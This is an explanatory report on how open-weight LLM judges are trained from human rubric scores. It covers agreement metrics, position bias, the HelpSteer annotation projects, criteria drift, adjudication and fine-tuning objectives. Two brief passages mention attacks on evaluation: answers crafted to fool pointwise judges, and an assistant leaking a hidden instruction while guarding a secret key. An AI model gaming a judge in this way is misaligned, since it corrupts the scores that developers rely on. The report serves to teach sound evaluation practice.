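# Training open-source LLM judges on rubric-guided human annotation

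## What is a trained LLM judge, and why train an open one?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or classifies text written by other models. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, filter data and supply the reward when they train other models. To train a judge, developers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using example judgements. Each example pairs a text with a label, which is the score, preference or class the judge should learn to reproduce. This report focuses on labels from annotators, people who score text using a rubric, which is a set of written criteria with a scale and a description of what earns each score. Several well-known open judges learned instead from another AI model's labels.

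### Why string matching fails

A script can grade an answer to 17 times 23 by checking for 391, but open-ended questions have no single correct wording. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, which can be a poor measure of whether the two agree in meaning. "The reading room opens at nine" shares no words with "You can get in from 9 a.m.", which means the same thing, but shares all its words with "The reading room never opens at nine", which contradicts it.

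*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how little these counts reveal. Five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, and the researchers compared the answers with the replies people had posted. On BLEU-1, which counts single words, the five models scored between 21.1 and 22.6 out of 100. Answers taken from a different question still scored about 16.6. Falcon3-10B came first on BLEU-1 and Qwen2.5-7B on BLEU-4, which also counts longer sequences. The scores may be close partly because the models are similar, since three LLM judges in the same study also separated them only weakly.

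*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a strong LLM to evaluate other models' responses and called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", a name still used today.

### What a judge receives and returns

The input text contains a question, one or more answers, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer or a source document. The output is a verdict, with or without a written explanation.

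A pointwise judge scores a single answer, while a pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the pairwise case as $(Q, R_1, R_2) \to (C, \hat{V})$, where $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the responses, $C$ is an optional explanation, and $\hat{V}$ is the verdict. The paper's half-page prompt puts correctness first, rules out judging by style or length, and allows only "A" or "B" as output.

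*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the trade-offs between scoring answers one at a time (pointwise) and comparing them two at a time (pairwise). Pairwise comparison tends to match human opinion better, but its preferences can be circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so a full ranking requires comparing every pair. Ranking 20 answers takes 20 pointwise calls or 190 pairwise calls, and 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Pairwise verdicts are also influenced more by surface traits such as length and tone, while pointwise scores are easier to inflate with text written to fool the judge.

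Criterion-by-criterion judging gives a separate verdict on each aspect of quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics (one overall judgement), analytic rubrics (a graded score per dimension) and atomic rubrics (a yes or no per criterion). *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of atomic judging with 2,458 items, each containing a model's output, one criterion and a human yes or no. In one example, an assistant refuses to reveal a secret key but mentions the hidden instruction that forbids it. The criterion concerns hidden instructions, but the judge wrongly passes the answer because the key stayed secret.

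### A rubric at work

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, trained a small judge on human scores of answers about the Singapore Prison Service. Their rubric has six criteria, each scored from −2 to 2. Here are three, with shortened anchors (the descriptions attached to each score).

| Criterion | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Gaps seriously mislead | Several gaps; only partly usable | A few supporting details missing | All that is needed, tiny omissions | Nothing missing |
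| Accuracy | False or invented content | Several errors or unclear claims | Mostly right, minor errors | No significant error | Correct and checkable throughout |
| Conciseness | Very wordy | Noticeable repetition | Some surplus words | Little repetition | No surplus words |

Suppose a library's web page says that its reading room is open on weekdays from nine to five, and that visitors must book a day ahead and show photo identification. Someone asks how to visit and gets the answer, "Book a day ahead, then come any day between nine and five."

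The answer earns a 2 for conciseness. For accuracy, 0 seems right because the answer makes one mistake, which is that "any day" is wrong for weekends. An annotator who imagines a visitor arriving on a Saturday might score it lower. Completeness is harder to score because the answer leaves out the identification that visitors need to get in. That could count as a missing supporting detail (0) or as a gap that makes the answer only partly usable (−1). The second reading seems better, but the anchors allow either. An atomic criterion such as "Does the answer mention photo identification?" would remove the doubt, but every question would need its own list of criteria.

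Wang and Lee's judge receives the source text, the question and the answer, and returns six numbers of this sort with no explanation.

### Measuring agreement

Two careful people can differ by a point on the reading-room answer, so a judge's match with one person means little until one knows how well people match each other. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters everyone, because raters agree partly by luck, and luck does more of the work when one label is common. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

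$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random at their own pass rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators mark 100 answers. Both pass 60, both fail 20, and they disagree on the other 20, with each annotator passing ten that the other fails. Raw agreement is 0.80. Each annotator passes 70 answers and fails 30, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

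For comparison, the two independent groups of people who labelled Peng and colleagues' items agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808. By contrast, *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a check in which an LLM judge matched the human labels on 102 of 105 responses. The judge labelled every response faithful and missed the three inaccuracies that people had found. Chance agreement in that sample is also 102/105, so kappa is 0. With only three bad responses, the sample could show little about the judge's ability to catch one.

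Measured agreement also depends on which verdicts are counted. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's pairwise verdicts with the votes of human experts, mostly graduate students. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Part of the drop comes from a lower chance baseline, since random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them, but agreement is clearly weaker even after allowing for that.

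Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement among the raters, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all their labels were shuffled at random. On the 100 answers above, alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Wang and Lee chose alpha for their five-point scale because it handles any number of raters and can weight a disagreement by its size. If the weights are squared distances, a disagreement between −2 and 2 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

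None of these statistics shows that the raters are right. Krishnappa and colleagues' three LLM judges, for example, reached an alpha of at least 0.85, but that measures only how much the models agreed with each other.

### Consistent accuracy

A pairwise judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on pairs of deliberately similar answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 24%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. These models date from 2023, but testing both orders has since become standard practice.

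Consistent accuracy, as Singh and colleagues define it, counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Over a set $P$ of pairs, with $\bar{x}$ for the pair $x$ in reverse order and $V^*$ for the correct verdict:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \wedge \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\right]$$

A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0, although its ordinary accuracy over both orders is 50%. A judge that flips a coin each time scores 25%. Singh and colleagues tested an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of maths solutions, using an answer key for the correct verdicts, and report a score of 30.8%, which is slightly better than guessing.

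### Prompted judges, trained judges and reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that is instructed to judge but not trained to do so. Anyone can change its criteria by editing the prompt, but *Verdict* (2025) points out that such judges are sensitive to the prompt's design, formatting and examples.

A reward model returns a bare number. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, give the usual training objective, in which $a^+$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $a^-$ the one they rejected:

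$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(R(q,a^+) - R(q,a^-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. A reward model usually gives no explanation. Its criteria come from the preferences it was trained on, so users cannot give it a new rubric.

A trained judge falls between the two. It normally still reads instructions and writes its verdict as text, but it has been trained to match a particular set of judgements. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning as ways to do this. The judgements can come from people or from other models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four early open judges. JudgeLM and Prometheus learned from GPT-4's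 labels, and PandaLM learned from GPT-3.5's. The paper lists people as the source only for Auto-J.

### Why train an open one?

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. ("Open-source" strictly also requires open code and data, though many people use the terms interchangeably.) There are three common practical reasons for wanting an open-weight judge. The first is cost. Wang and Lee's judge has 1.7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. The second is privacy, since medical or legal text can stay on an organization's own machines. The third is a fixed version. A vendor can change or withdraw the model behind a paid interface, and scores from before and after the change are then no longer comparable.

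Fixing a judge's version makes its scores repeatable but not more accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two prompted open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92%. Their scores had correlations of 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, with the average of nine human annotators. The gap between repeatability and accuracy is clear, but the exact correlations deserve little weight because this is a small single-author study, all the answers came from one very weak generator (the model being judged), and the annotators agreed with one another unusually closely.

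Any downloadable model offers privacy and a fixed version, trained or not, so the case for *training* one has to rest on cost and a closer fit to particular annotators. Prompting the best model available is a strong alternative. Peng and colleagues measured judges against human labels using balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on satisfied and on unsatisfied criteria, so guessing scores 50. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7, compared with a human reference score of 94.5. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4, compared with 90.5 for the human reference. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the test, scored 92.2 on the reports and 84.3 on the coding sessions without any judge training. Llama-3.1-8B, a common starting point for trained judges, scored 51.6 on the reports.

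However, Peng and colleagues had removed any of those criteria that called for subjective preference. On Wang and Lee's rubric, which includes graded criteria like completeness, the best prompted model, GPT-5-mini, reached an alpha of only 0.25 with the human annotators, while their trained judge reached 0.58. The size of that lead is uncertain. They made reworded copies of their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so versions of the same item may be in both, and they tested no prompted models outside the GPT family. Still, the result makes training attractive because it suggests that when a rubric's boundaries are fuzzy, a small model can learn where a specific group of people draws them.

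### Five ways text can differ from the training data

Huang and colleagues found that trained judges do well on tests resembling their training data but generalize poorly beyond it. Text is out-of-distribution when it differs from the judge's training data, and it can differ in five ways. A judge trained to score answers about library rules can illustrate them.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
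| Task or format | The judge must now choose between two answers, or mark a whole conversation |
| Domain | The answers concern medication instead of library rules |
| Question | The pages are still about libraries, but the questions are new or harder |
| Generator | A model released after the judge's training writes the answers |
| Style | The content is the same, but longer, smoother or more heavily formatted |

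Singh and colleagues group domain and difficulty under the distribution of questions, and generator and style under the distribution of responses, because either distribution can change without the other, as when new models answer existing questions. In practice, the shifts tend to occur together. A new generator has its own style, and a new domain brings new questions, so a drop in accuracy on a new dataset is rarely enough to show which shift caused it.

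Test data must be built deliberately to isolate one shift. Huang and colleagues tested for style with LLMBar, which includes pairs in which the wrong answer looks better. Singh and colleagues tested for unseen questions by comparing fresh answers to training questions with answers to questions the judge had never seen, using the same generators for both. They also drew both answers in each pair from a single generator, so that the judge could not learn to prefer one model's style instead of learning to recognize correct answers.

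## How are human scores collected with a rubric?

The team first chooses prompts and generators, which determines what text will later count as out-of-distribution. It then drafts the criteria and the scale, asks a few people to score the same small batch independently, studies where they disagree, and revises the rubric. Labelling at scale begins only after this revision, with two or more people scoring each item and a procedure for settling disagreements.

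NVIDIA has released several open collections of human scores built roughly this way. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes one that is now mainly of historical interest, because its answers come from old models and a larger collection has succeeded it. It is still worth studying because the team measured agreement both before and after cleaning the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the successor, which has about four times as many pairs of answers.

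### Choosing prompts and generators

Over 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. A few popular topics would dominate a random sample, so the team sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and drew evenly from each. The annotators were about 1,000 people in the United States hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They could not assess prompts that contained code or were not in English, so the team removed those. This kept guesswork out of the labels, but it also means that HelpSteer2 has no human scores for programs to train a judge on.

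The answers being scored should also come from a variety of models. NVIDIA's own models wrote about 86% of the HelpSteer2 answers, so a judge trained on them would mostly learn what good and bad answers look like in one family of models. HelpSteer3-Preference used 17 models from six developers. It also added science questions, code in 14 programming languages and conversations in 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed software engineering experience, and multilingual annotators needed fluency in the language. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

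The two answers in each pair always came from different models. This makes the contrasts clear, but it also lets a judge learn to prefer one model's style. Singh and colleagues prevented this by drawing both answers from the same model.

### Drafting the criteria and the scale

HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The complexity and verbosity scores don't measure quality, since a long answer may be good or bad. Wang and colleagues argue that scoring length separately helps a model distinguish length from quality.

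Even when annotators score each attribute separately, the scores may not reflect separate judgements. In the finished data, helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94. The team attributes this to the fluency of the answers, which leaves factual errors to determine how helpful each one is. Annotators may instead have formed one overall impression and entered it twice. Either way, a judge trained on both scores learns little more than it would from one.

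The HelpSteer3 guidelines combine correctness and completeness in a single scale from 1 to 5. A 4 means that a small amount of information is missing but nothing is misleading, and a 3 means that correct and incorrect information are mixed. The library answer from the previous section ("Book a day ahead, then come any day between nine and five") would probably get a 3, because it is wrong about weekends and doesn't mention the photo identification. The score alone doesn't show which fault the annotator had in mind, so the form also has tick boxes such as "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing".

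After scoring both answers, the annotator compares them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators must pick a side even when the answers are close, although they can reject both as invalid. They must also justify the choice in 10 to 50 words, which makes careless clicking harder and gives reviewers something to check. Annotators may search the web for facts but may not use an LLM, since labels presented as human could then come from a model.

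The guidelines also require annotators to skip certain tasks, including, as a sensible precaution, any request for medical, legal or financial advice. A judge trained on these scores therefore has no human-scored examples of such advice, even though one reason to want an open judge is to evaluate private medical and legal text.

### Piloting the rubric

A pilot lets the team find where careful annotators interpret the rubric differently. Suppose two annotators score the library answer for completeness on Wang and Lee's scale, and one gives 0 while the other gives −1. When they compare notes, they find that they agree about the answer but disagree about whether photo identification is a "supporting detail". The team can then add a rule that a missing fact counts as a serious gap if not knowing it would stop the visitor getting in. If each annotator had scored different answers, the team would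 not have noticed the problem and would have trained the judge on scores based on two interpretations of the rubric.

Annotators have to score answers independently. If they discuss an answer first, or one sees another's score, they may agree for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

HelpSteer2 shows how rough first labels can be. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, weighting each disagreement by the square of its size.

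| Attribute | First labels | After changes to guidelines and quality control | After removing disputed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The team based their guidelines on those of an earlier project, but they still had to settle basic questions as they went. For example, they had to decide whether coherence covers consistency with earlier turns of the conversation, and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

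Other changes besides these clarifications helped raise agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. The team kept only the three closest annotations for each sample, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed. The last rise, to 0.791, came entirely from dropping the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Over the whole project, the team and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations.

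Annotator agreement on coherence, measured by kappa, stayed low throughout, but this probably overstates how much annotators disagreed. The average coherence score in the final data was 3.64 out of 4. Because nearly every answer got the same high score, the agreement expected by chance was high, which lowers kappa.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people work out what they want partly by grading. They call this criteria drift, in which graders need criteria to score outputs but revise those criteria as they score. Piloting does not account for this drift, because it is based on the assumption that people already know what they want and only need better words for it.

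In one study, nine practitioners who had built products with LLMs each had up to 40 minutes to use a tool called EvalGen. The tool uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria and write automatic checks for them. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers sorted notes and transcripts into themes.

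Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they had not anticipated, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any output that extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs contained a stray ordinary noun, both wanted to require only that *most* items be proper nouns.

One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing that it was bad. If label quality were measured by consistency, those marks would look reliable even though they didn't reflect the grader's opinion.

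Participants also interpreted some criteria differently. Everyone had a rule against hashtags, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left out of the output entirely, while another wanted it included without the symbol. The same automatic check matched the second participant's marks but not the first's.

Nine people working for under an hour on one small task cannot show how common drift is. The participants were also inventing their own criteria, so they probably changed their minds more than trained annotators with a written guideline would. Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a different model can make different mistakes. The sessions were too short to test this. Still, the midcourse clarifications in HelpSteer2 suggest that something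 similar happens in large projects, and a team probably cannot write a complete rubric before looking at outputs.

Labels collected before a rubric edit can conflict with those collected after it. For example, an output with two proper nouns and one ordinary noun fails under the original rule but passes under the revised one. If both kinds of label stay in the training data, the judge gets contradictory examples with nothing to explain the difference. The simplest protection is to record which version of the rubric each label follows, and to regrade or discard the labels that an edit affects. Shankar and colleagues recommend regrading and suggest collecting a separate grade for each criterion. With separate grades, a change to one criterion leaves the labels for the others intact.

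Looking at outputs before choosing criteria also helps. The two participants who graded some outputs first both found it useful, and one who had not done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first.

### Labelling at scale

Once the rubric is reasonably stable, the main danger is human error. HelpSteer2 had three people score every answer and added two more if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The average was 3.41 people per answer, which implies that about one answer in five needed the extra pair. This method requires fewer scores than using five people for every answer, and it adds people where the label is least certain.

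HelpSteer3-Preference also had three to five people score each sample. The team kept the three closest scores, dropped the sample if those spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. If five annotators give −2, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the closest three are 1, 1 and 2, so the final label is 1 and the −2 from the annotator who preferred the other answer has no effect.

The case for discarding outliers comes from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the other part of the successor project. Its pool of over 7,000 annotators wrote criticism of each answer, with an overall verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". In early samples, the team found that a lone dissenter was usually mistaken, as when one person called an answer slightly helpful and four called it perfect. That is plausible for slips of attention, but the dissenter may also be the only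 one who checked a fact or noticed that a visitor without identification would be turned away. The HelpSteer2 team also acknowledged that some differences come from taste rather than error, and filtering scores by their distance from the others cannot separate the two.

Filtering also makes agreement look better than it was. If five people marked every answer pass or fail by flipping a coin, at least three of them would match on every answer. Keeping only the three closest marks would then produce a kappa of 1, although the labels would contain no information. The effect is weaker with longer scales and with only three annotators on most items, but filtering still raises measured agreement. The HelpSteer3-Preference team calculated its weighted kappa of 0.890 after filtering, with values ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual samples to 0.897 for code. This kappa measures how consistent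 the released labels are rather than how often two annotators would agree on a new answer. It is therefore the wrong benchmark for a judge that must score every answer it receives, including the contentious ones.

Different groups of annotators may also use the same scale differently. Scale AI's annotators scored the general, science and code samples, and their scores mostly averaged near −2 or 2. Annotators at another company, Translated, scored the multilingual samples, and their scores clustered near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, were easier and left less to choose between the responses. The source of the prompts cannot be the whole explanation, since the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. When each company scores a different kind of text, a team can't tell whether the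 annotators or the text caused the difference unless both companies also score a shared batch.

Quality control has to continue after the pilot because annotators do not always follow instructions. In HelpSteer3, a separate group of annotators had to rewrite answers according to the written criticism. Many early rewrites followed the editor's own opinion instead. They also shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, which Wang and colleagues suspect is partly because deleting text is easier than writing it. The researchers had the tasks redone and used the bad rewrites as negative examples for training.

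### Labelling one criterion at a time

Peng and colleagues (2026) collected the human labels for their test of atomic judging by asking a person one yes-or-no question about an answer, instead of having them score it on several scales. This method needs criteria that a yes or no can settle, so the researchers audited 300 criteria from existing collections before labelling. They removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A demand for "the most up-to-date information", for example, has no definite answer unless someone fixes a date or a source. They also removed criteria that bundled several independent conditions.

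The researchers used their pilot partly to choose annotators. Four professional teams competed for the research reports and five for the coding sessions. The most accurate team in each group scored over 90% on the pilot and got the work. The researchers then went through the pilot errors with the chosen teams and clarified the guidelines.

The written rules are a good example of what annotators need even for a yes-or-no question:

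- A paraphrase counts, unless the criterion demands exact wording.
- A "yes" needs positive evidence; the absence of an obvious violation is not enough.
- A plan to do something does not count as having done it, so annotators must check what the model's tools returned.
- If the evidence cannot settle the question, the annotator flags the item and does not guess.

This work took about 500 person-hours, or roughly 12 minutes for each of the 2,458 labels. At the researchers' reference rate of $49 an hour for skilled technical work in the United States, that comes to about $24,500, or roughly $10 per label. Much of the time went to reading, because the average coding session is 49,400 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the evidence for a single criterion may be scattered throughout it.

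Costs like these lead researchers to use labels from models. For *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two people label 506 difficult items independently and resolve their disagreements by discussion. The team then used those items to design an automatic procedure, which labelled the 3,486 items they released. Four models judge each criterion, and two stronger models rule on the cases where the four remain split. The procedure discards items on which the two stronger models disagree. When people checked 160 of the results, they agreed with the procedure on 85.0%, with a kappa of 0.702. That is respectable for items chosen because models disagreed about them, but about one label in seven still conflicted with human judgement. The procedure also drops any criterion on which all four models agree in the first round, so a mistake that all four share at that stage never reaches the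 test.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using human labels only to check the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its 44,102 criteria for research reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the reports meet them. At 12 minutes per label, people would need about 9,000 hours to grade a single research system on all the criteria. They would work faster than that, since they could grade many criteria after reading a report once, but most teams still could not have people label everything.

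### Adjudication

When two annotators disagree, averaging their scores makes sense on a scale, but for a yes-or-no label someone has to go back to the evidence. Peng and colleagues had the hired teams and an internal group label every item separately, then rechecked the roughly 235 items on which the two sets of labels differed. This helps keep one person's mistake from becoming the final label, but it misses cases where both make the same mistake, because nobody rechecks items with matching labels.

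The researchers then scored both groups against the final labels. The hired annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 95.40 on research reports and 94.76 on coding sessions. The internal group reached 93.58 and 86.24. The internal group's coding score is low partly because only 145 of the 843 coding labels are "no", so an error on one of those lowers balanced accuracy roughly five times as much as an error on a "yes".

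These scores flatter the annotators because their own labels helped to settle the answers. Whenever the two groups agreed, their shared label became the official one, and both got credit for it whether or not it was true. Whenever they disagreed on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them had to be right. If $a$ is the share of items on which they agreed, their average raw accuracy is therefore

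$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

With $a$ = 0.904, the average is 95.2%. Adjudication determines which group is counted as correct in each dispute, but the average depends only on how often the two groups agreed. It would be the same if every dispute were settled by a coin flip. Balanced accuracy weights the errors differently, so the published figures do not follow this formula exactly, but shared mistakes raise them in the same way.

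This matters when a judge is measured against the human score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 94.7 on research reports looks level with the human reference of 94.5, which is the average of the two groups. But if both groups overlooked a missing citation that the model caught, the model loses a point and both groups gain one. A new annotator who did not help settle the labels would give a fairer human score. Rechecking a random sample of the items the two groups agreed on would also show how many mistakes they shared.

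## How is a judge trained from the scores?

Some methods of training a judge need only the annotators' labels. Others also need a written explanation for each label. Since people rarely write these, developers often generate them with another AI model, and that model's judgments then influence the judge.

### Turning a score into a training example

A training example has an input and a target output. In Wang and Lee's study of the small judge for prison-service answers, the input is an instruction followed by the source text, the question and the answer. The target is six numbers. For the library answer ("Book a day ahead, then come any day between nine and five"), the source text would be the library's web page, and the question would be the one about how to visit. If an annotator gave −1 for completeness, 0 for accuracy and 2 for everything else, the target in Wang and Lee's order would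 be "2, 2, −1, 2, 0, 2".

Their sample instruction lists the six criteria and the range of the scale but not the anchors, so the model has to learn the difference between a −1 and a 0 from the scores alone.

Wang and Lee also kept both annotators' scores instead of merging them, so the same answer can appear once with a completeness score of −1 and once with 0. A model trained on both does best by assigning each score half the probability. This accurately reflects the annotators' disagreement, but the judge must still output a single score when it is used.

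A pairwise example contains two answers, and its target is "A" or "B". To discourage the model from favouring one position, developers often add a copy with the answers swapped and the label changed to match. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) did this in *JudgeLM* and also mixed examples with and without a reference answer, having found that a judge trained on only one kind performed poorly on the other.

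The main training methods use the label in different ways:

| Method | Use of the label | Source of the written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on scores | The model learns to output it | None needed |
| SFT on critiques and scores | The model learns to output it after (or before) a critique | A person or another model |
| DPO | It sorts the model's own judgements into right and wrong | The model in training |
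| Reinforcement learning | A verdict that matches it earns a reward | The model in training |

### Supervised fine-tuning on scores alone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the target, one token at a time. For an input $x$ and a target made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token. If it gives the correct score a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds 0.11. The sum covers only the target, not the input, so the model learns to score web pages and answers without also learning to write them.

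For a pairwise judge, the target can be a single token. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) trains the judge by maximizing the log-probability of whichever token, "A" or "B", matches the preference label.

This loss doesn't depend on the distance between scores. If the label is −2 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to −1 or to 2, the opposite end of the scale. Krippendorff's alpha can penalize the larger error far more heavily, so a team that evaluates a judge with alpha may be measuring error differently than it did in training.

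### Supervised fine-tuning on a critique and a score

If the target contains a critique $c$ followed by a score $s$, the same loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, c)$$

A language model writes from left to right, so its score can depend on its critique only if the critique comes first. Zhu and colleagues put the scores first so that users could skip the reasons and save time. Their smallest judge could compare 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight data-centre graphics cards.

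A less obvious drawback of training on critiques is that the model can reduce its loss considerably by imitating how critics write, without getting better at telling good answers from bad. If a critique is 150 tokens long and the score is one token, 150 of the 151 terms in the loss come from the critique.

A comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *EnGRICH* suggests that this happens even when people write the critiques. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on 12,000 examples with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and tested them on seven benchmarks. The average score of Gemma3-12B rose from 63.1 to 65.2, but that of Qwen3-4B fell from 62.9 to 61.4. A reinforcement learning method limited to the same 12,000 examples reached 66.6 with Gemma and 65.9 with Qwen. The critiques evidently contained useful information that the models did not learn well by imitating them.

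### Who labelled the data for the early open judges?

Most developers of the early open judges had no human critiques. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) considered it impractical to collect enough judgements from people, so they used human labels only for the test set. For the training set, they had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers and explain its choices. They discarded any pair for which GPT-3.5's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, which left 300,000 examples.

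GPT-4 supplied the scores and reasons for JudgeLM's 100,000 training examples. Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time and contrast this with a maximum of 82% agreement between people on MT-bench, an older test. The comparison is misleading because JudgeLM was trained to reproduce GPT-4's judgments and then tested against GPT-4's labels, while the people on MT-bench independently judged different text.

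Auto-J is the hardest to classify. Huang and colleagues list people as the source of its labels, but the paper that introduced it, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), describes a smaller human role. GPT-4 wrote every critique and verdict. The researchers took pairwise examples from public datasets of human preferences and discarded any pair on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human label, which left 3,436 pairs. They also used 960 GPT-4 ratings of single answers, with no human labels to check them against.

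| Judge | Source of verdicts and explanations | Training examples | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | GPT-3.5 | 300,000 | Labels for the test set |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 100,000 | A recheck of the validation set |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 100,000 | 50 starting rubrics |
| Auto-J | GPT-4 | 4,396 | Preferences that filtered the 3,436 pairs |

Auto-J's filter removes many of GPT-4's mistakes, but it also prevents the judge from learning from human labels that differ from GPT-4's verdicts. Such disagreements were probably common, since GPT-4 matched the human label on only 62.3% of Auto-J's test pairs, with ties included. If the training pairs were similar, the filter discarded more than a third of them.

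### Giving the judge a rubric

Li, Sun and colleagues wrote 332 criteria covering 58 kinds of task and showed them to GPT-4 when it judged pairs. They left the criteria out of Auto-J's input because early versions that received them often just paraphrased them. Auto-J instead had to learn the criteria from GPT-4's critiques. Because the model holds the criteria only in its weights, users cannot easily replace them.

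Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, kept the rubric in the input so that users could write their own. Prometheus receives four things:

- the instruction that the generator was given
- the response to judge
- a rubric with one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5
- a reference answer that deserves a 5

The judge returns written feedback and then a score. With a reference answer, it can compare two texts instead of solving the problem itself, but someone has to supply that answer for every question.

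A judge trained on a single rubric could ignore the rubric text and still score well in training, so Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics and used GPT-4 to expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for each score, along with feedback. This produced 100,000 examples.

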